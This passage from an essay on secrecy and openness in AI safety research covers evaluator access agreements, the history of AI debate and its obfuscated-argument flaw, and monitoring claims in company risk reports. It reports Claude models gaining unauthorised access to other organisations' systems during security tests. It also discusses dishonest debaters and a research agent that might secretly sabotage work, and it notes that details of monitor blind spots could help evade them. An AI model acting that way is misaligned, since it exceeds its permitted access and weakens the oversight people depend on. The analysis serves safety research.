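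Earlier reviews show what such control can involve. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing an openly released model. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft. METR did so and said that its conclusions stayed the same. According to a note accompanying METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text. But the investigators also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may therefore soften a report even if the company requests no cuts.

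On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to its source code, training data and researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could withhold information to protect intellectual property and choose which employees some evaluators could meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators describe these limits in their own announcements.

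The terms for one evaluator, Apollo Research, partly distinguish protecting secrets from censoring findings. As quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each cut affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

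These agreements cover outsiders' findings, not the companies' own research papers, so they don't show how often companies withhold oversight methods. But the negotiators faced the same problem. A person with knowledge of earlier reviews told Reuters that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. A critic's error rates are an example, because they also show how useful the critic is for training.

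A company could adapt Apollo's terms to its own oversight papers. If it published the critic's results but withheld the training recipe, an outside reviewer with access to both could explain which claims the published evidence supported and which depended on the recipe. Readers still couldn't be sure why the company had withheld the recipe, but they would know how much they couldn't check without it.

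## What withholding costs in errors and lost progress

When a group keeps an oversight result private, outsiders can't find the result's errors, other groups may repeat the work, independent researchers have to choose problems without knowing what companies have already tried, and other developers go on supervising their models with weaker methods. MIRI expected some of these problems when it adopted its rule of secrecy. Its research was far from anything a developer could use, while scalable oversight methods can apply to models already in use.

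### How each cost arises

It is unusually hard for a company to notice errors in its own oversight research. When a new way of training a model to do mathematics fails, developers find out because the model gets problems wrong. But a model trained against a new judge with a blind spot can still earn high scores, because the same judge awards them. Someone has to test the judge with a method that doesn't share the blind spot, and the company's staff may struggle to do this if they built and checked the judge with the same data, models and assumptions.

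Suppose a judge has 20 separate weaknesses and the company's reviewers find 80% of them, which leaves four. A second internal team with the same habits might find none of those four, while an equally skilled outside team that works in a completely different way would find about three.

Duplicated work wastes time that safety researchers may not have. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that if companies don't share their safety research, each one needs its own copy of every research team. Suppose five companies each spend six months on a method that doesn't work. If one of them had tried it first and published the failure, the other four could have saved a total of 24 months. Researchers rarely get much credit for writing up a failure, so these results can easily go unpublished even when nobody has decided to hide them.

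Some repetition is useful, since a second attempt can show whether the first was right. But the two groups have to compare their results, and two secret projects can't. The same essay suggests that secrecy may have one benefit, because a company that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to build its own safety team. That team may understand the methods better, and the company has fewer people left to work on capabilities. But a company that doesn't care enough about safety to pay for this work could go without it.

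Outside researchers who don't know what companies have done can spend a year on a question that a company has already answered. They can also avoid an obvious question because they assume that some company must be working on it, and the essay warns that this could leave obvious directions neglected.

Restrictions on publishing also affect what company researchers choose to study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers who didn't expect to get a paper cleared wondered why they should spend time on it. Counts of withheld papers leave out studies that researchers decided not to start for this reason.

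When a company withholds a safety method, other developers may release models that the method would have made safer. In the earlier formula this loss is *S*, which is hard to separate from *C* for a dual-use method. The other three losses are easier to reduce, because a company can often report a dead end, say which questions it has studied, or let a few outsiders look for errors, all without revealing how to train a stronger model.

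*On closed-door AI safety research* also considers whether withholding could help by letting careless companies fail in public. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which other companies' safety methods might have prevented. The essay suggests that the incident was useful as a visible argument for stronger rules. But a company that withheld a method for this reason would be relying on its rivals' failures staying small.

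### Debate in theory: a flaw and two repairs

In debate, two models argue for competing answers and a person judges the arguments. It has one of the longest public records of any scalable oversight method. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a small experiment, they had two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see only six pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

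The paper's main argument was theoretical. A judge can settle a dispute about a long calculation by checking only a small part of it. The honest debater points to a step that is wrong, the two sides argue about that step alone, and they keep narrowing the dispute until they reach something the judge can check. The paper proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a manageable amount of memory, though the calculation may take an impractically long time.

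The proof depends on perfect play, meaning the honest debater always knows which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested this assumption at OpenAI by having people debate difficult questions, many of them about physics, in front of judges who couldn't answer them alone. They found that dishonest debaters could use a vague term and change its meaning later. They fixed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

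Cross-examination did not solve a deeper problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to say which step was wrong, and often the dishonest debater didn't know which step it was either.

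Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a 1,000-digit number is prime. The honest debater has run a fast test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors, and finding them could be far beyond any published method. The dishonest debater argues that there are no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. It can guess and ask the opponent to divide that half again, but it might have to guess correctly about 1,660 times in a row to reach a factor that the judge could check.

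The honest debater could reply that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix, and that the problem might also limit iterated amplification, which relies on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a partial answer in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They assumed that the question can be answered by a step-by-step procedure of manageable length, in which some steps may need human judgement. An honest debater that has carried out the procedure knows what should happen at every step, so it can find where its opponent goes wrong. They proved that this debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that can use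 exponentially more, and that the judge needs to check only a small part of the procedure. When the human judgements are partly random, the proof also requires that small changes in them have only a limited effect on the final answer.

In the example of the 1,000-digit number, the honest debater could set out the fast test and defend each step. But AI models make many judgements without a procedure they could lay out for a judge. For example, a model may correctly flag a piece of code as unsafe because of what it learned from millions of examples. The 2023 proof doesn't cover such judgements.

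The same three researchers addressed it more directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presents a design that Google DeepMind's safety team later described as part of its work. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim, which the prover breaks up in turn, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

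Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true, but one is false. The estimator can't tell which, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If it treats the steps as independent, it gives the whole argument only about a 37% chance of being sound, and the judge has good reason to doubt it. To restore the judge's confidence, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, it can't make a better estimate than 99% for any step, so it can't expect to gain by challenging one.

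The same small doubts would also reduce the credibility of an honest prover's sound 100-step argument to 37%. The proof therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the estimates for its parts change slightly. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 steps to be true would easily qualify. Under this assumption, the paper proves that an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent.

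Nobody has shown how many of the questions people want AI systems to answer have stable arguments. The proof also describes what ideal debaters could do, and ordinary training might not produce them. Even so, the remaining problem is much more precise than it was in 2018, when the theory assumed that honest debaters could find every flaw.

This history partly supports both sides of the dispute about secrecy. Researchers at OpenAI found the flaw in their own company's proposal, so a company can sometimes discover a serious problem without outside help. But people at other organisations made the repairs, three and five years later. Irving had left for DeepMind before Barnes and Christiano described the problem. If OpenAI had kept their work private, Irving, one of the people best able to repair debate, might not have known exactly what was wrong with it.

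Debate is also a favourable case for openness. The theoretical papers offered little that a company could immediately use to train a stronger model, so publishing them carried only a small risk of advancing capabilities. Publishing a tested recipe for training a verifier could attract equally useful criticism and still do more harm than good.

### Experiments that disagreed

Researchers took longer to make sense of the experiments. Most early studies used the same kind of task, in which people or models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has read only part of it or none. This gives the debaters an advantage over the judge, like the one a very capable AI system would have over a person.

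Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported two negative results in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate, but reading passages that a person had selected from the story did. They then added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and judges did about equally well with and without the arguments.

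A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debates were longer exchanges between people, and the judge could see only the arguments and short quotations from the story. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

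In debate, the researchers traced 46% of the judges' mistakes to errors by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. In consultancy, they traced 52% to experts hiding the relevant evidence, which more skilled experts might do better. This suggests that as models become more capable, debate could improve and consultancy could get worse.

Akbir Khan and colleagues found support for that prediction with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. Weaker AI models acting as judges reached 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges identified the true answer more often.

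These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments helped someone who could also consult the text. Michael and colleagues asked whether two competing experts were better than one unreliable expert. The 60% figure in Khan and colleagues' study came from people who were mostly guessing, so almost any information about the story would have helped them.

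Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated some of these comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, as well as questions about images, and used weaker models instead of humans as judges. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Debate also did better than a judge answering alone on the reading tasks, where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results of this comparison were mixed on the other tasks. More capable debaters made the judge more accurate, but by less than earlier studies had found.

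This limit is important for scalable oversight because a company that wants to check code written by an AI agent can usually show the reviewer all of it. The reviewer lacks the skill or time to check it, and the evidence for debate was weaker in that situation. A company that had seen only the study by Khan and colleagues might have adopted debate for such work too confidently, and one that had seen only the 2022 results might have abandoned it.

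The checks were not fully independent. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University who later joined Anthropic, co-authored both 2022 papers, the 2023 paper and the study by Khan and colleagues. His willingness to publish differing results speaks well of the group, but researchers who share colleagues often share methods too. Kenton and colleagues, who worked at a separate company, showed how much the benefit depended on the task.

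Later work tested other parts of the case for debate:

- Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges became more accurate as a result. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge had no such benefit.
- Joshua Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the overseer is much weaker than the system it supervises. In one setting in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), where the stronger side led by 400 points on the Elo scale, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in their version of debate. It succeeded less than 14% of the time in the three other games they tested.
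- Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. People who already held mainstream views gained more than sceptics did.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, argues that a good method should give a model a higher score for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge, and proposes measuring that difference. It questions the use of judge accuracy to measure success, because accuracy doesn't directly show how strongly a method rewards honesty. The proposed measure is close to *a* − *b* in the earlier toy calculation, so better public measurement of oversight can also make it easier to choose methods that improve capabilities.

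*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage it. Before relying on debate, the company would still have to show that the agent had become good at debate, that doing well at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after deployment, and that the company can tolerate occasional errors. The existing experiments mainly concern judges' accuracy, so they address only part of this list.

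Google DeepMind's safety team had not published its debate experiments as of July 2026, and it may now have better evidence from them. If the experiments show that debate fails on some kinds of task, other groups may be repeating them. If they show that debate works, outside researchers can't look for a mistake like the one Barnes and Christiano found. A short delay while the team finishes its work would do little harm, but the harm grows with each project outsiders plan without the results.

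### Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it

Debate attracted an unusual amount of follow-up work. In a pilot study reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie examined ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

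The pilot is too small for a precise estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers reporting such a check. If one paper in ten did, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. Navaie also coded every paper alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A larger study, with two people coding each of at least 30 papers, was still in progress.

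The measure also misses replications published after the original paper, as they usually are, because the original can't cite them. The first debate study by Parrish and colleagues would probably fail this test, even though several groups later examined the same question. So the pilot is better evidence that alignment researchers seldom arrange outside checks before publishing than that nobody checks their work afterwards. To measure later checking, someone would have to choose a set of papers and search for every attempt to replicate them.

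Another result from the pilot helps explain why later checks may also be uncommon. Only one of the ten papers met Navaie's standard for transparency, so outsiders may lack the material they need to test many published claims. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations in some detail, so researchers seem willing to say what might be wrong with their work.

Publishing can't prevent duplicated work if the people who would benefit don't read outside their own circle. Some researchers in natural language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability didn't engage with mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. The article connects this to a small community whose members often live and work together and share funders.

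So the value of outside checks in the earlier formula, *E*, should account for the chance that somebody will carry them out. In the example with a safety gain of 6, a capability harm of 10 and a 50% chance that others publish anyway, publishing broke even because *E* was 2. If a thorough check would be worth 4, but a published paper has only a one in four chance of receiving one, *E* is 1 and publishing is worse than withholding by 1.

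A group can raise the chance that outsiders check its result by releasing test data with the paper, paying another team to try to break the result, or asking a likely critic what evidence would be most useful. A group that does none of this may not get the scrutiny it gives as a reason to publish. Likewise, a group that withholds a paper because nobody would have checked it overlooks that it could have arranged for someone to do so.

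### What METR saw and the public didn't

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was low. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, relied partly on systems that monitor what the models do internally. The public version included an appendix on this monitoring and its limitations, but Anthropic also kept a fuller internal version.

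METR, the nonprofit that had also investigated the Hugging Face incident, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

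Barnes, METR's founder, described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and anyone could read that argument about debate and try to answer it. In 2026 the public learned that examples of weak monitoring existed and how they had affected the reviewers' opinion, but could not examine them. Other companies with similar monitors couldn't use the examples to check for the same weakness.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, and a future model might learn from the account too if it ended up in training data. But readers of the public version would still have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring. Readers can't correct for withheld evidence unless the company says whether it is favourable or unfavourable.

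Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report, without examining the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The reviewers weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

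METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment shows how much a trusted reviewer can tell the public when the evidence is commercially valuable, though it isn't a study of scalable oversight. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said the public risk report understated the acceleration.

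METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it had cut confidential details because they might help competitors speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which kinds of important evidence were missing.

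Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted: the information was commercially sensitive, and it might show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right decision. The statement doesn't show whether either reason would have been enough on its own.

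The redactions matter more here because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible readings and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. METR's view of what might slow progress also changed during the assessment. A second group of reviewers might have reached a different conclusion, but almost nobody else could see the evidence. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

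In METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders who disagree with either judgement can't settle the matter from the public report.

Some reviews of this kind hide less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. How much a trusted reviewer can tell the public therefore depends heavily on the subject. Scalable oversight methods are probably closer to the subject of the research assessment, because evidence that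 a judge works also helps other developers build one.

### Can companies check their own work?

A large AI company could reply that it doesn't need the public to find its mistakes. It employs hundreds of capable researchers who know its systems far better than outsiders do, and it can assign one team to look for flaws in another's results. It can also use AI systems to search for errors on a scale no academic group could match. If it wants a fresh opinion, it can invite a few reviewers and keep the details confidential.

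Good evidence supports part of this reply. OpenAI's researchers found the obfuscated arguments problem themselves. A trusted reviewer can also correct a company's reasoning. When METR (2026) first reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review, saying it expected the public version of the report to include changes.

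An internal search can miss something that a routine outside request reveals. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed those records in August while assembling material for METR.

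Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Having to organise its records for METR was enough to expose the missing incident, so METR didn't need to find it. Anthropic's much larger second search shows that the company could do the work once it knew there was a problem.

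In this field, an AI system used as an internal reviewer may have the same flaws it is checking for. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the argument that the company's models are unlikely to be misaligned. Claude may notice gaps in reasoning that people overlook. But if the models share a flaw that the company hasn't detected, Claude may share it too, so its approval is weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

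Internal checks and trusted reviewers therefore reduce the harm from undetected errors but don't eliminate it. They work best when the reviewers can see the underlying data, use methods that the company didn't choose and publish their disagreements. They help less with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. A reviewer can tell a company that its version of debate fails on long arguments, but fixing that may take an idea that only a mathematician at another organisation would have. The 2025 repair to debate took five years to appear, even though the problem was public.

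Checking a result inside one company does not stop another from repeating the work, so most duplication remains. A reviewer that worked with several companies could notice that they were all pursuing the same failed method, but confidentiality agreements would normally prevent it from telling them. Companies could permit the reviewer to report dead ends without naming anyone. These reports would save the most time if they explained why the method failed, but that explanation is also what a rival would find most useful.

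Outside researchers would also still be choosing problems without knowing what companies had already studied, although companies could fix much of this without revealing any methods. A trusted reviewer could publish a list showing which questions at least one company had studied and which none had. Academics could then avoid a question that several companies had already tested and work on one that they had all ignored. The list would reveal something about the companies' interests, so they might prefer broad descriptions such as "debate on programming tasks", which would still be more useful to academics than guessing.

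*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes two other partial remedies. Companies could publish short notes on early or uncertain results, which take much less effort than full papers. They could also give outside researchers more access to their models, including the models' full written reasoning, under confidentiality agreements. That access would let outsiders study problems that companies hadn't examined, but it wouldn't tell them what the companies already knew.

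Trusted review helps least with the problem of safety methods not reaching other developers. A reviewer might learn that one company's critic catches a kind of error that another's misses. If the reviewer has promised both companies confidentiality, it can't tell the second how to fix the problem, and it may not be allowed to say that anyone has solved it.
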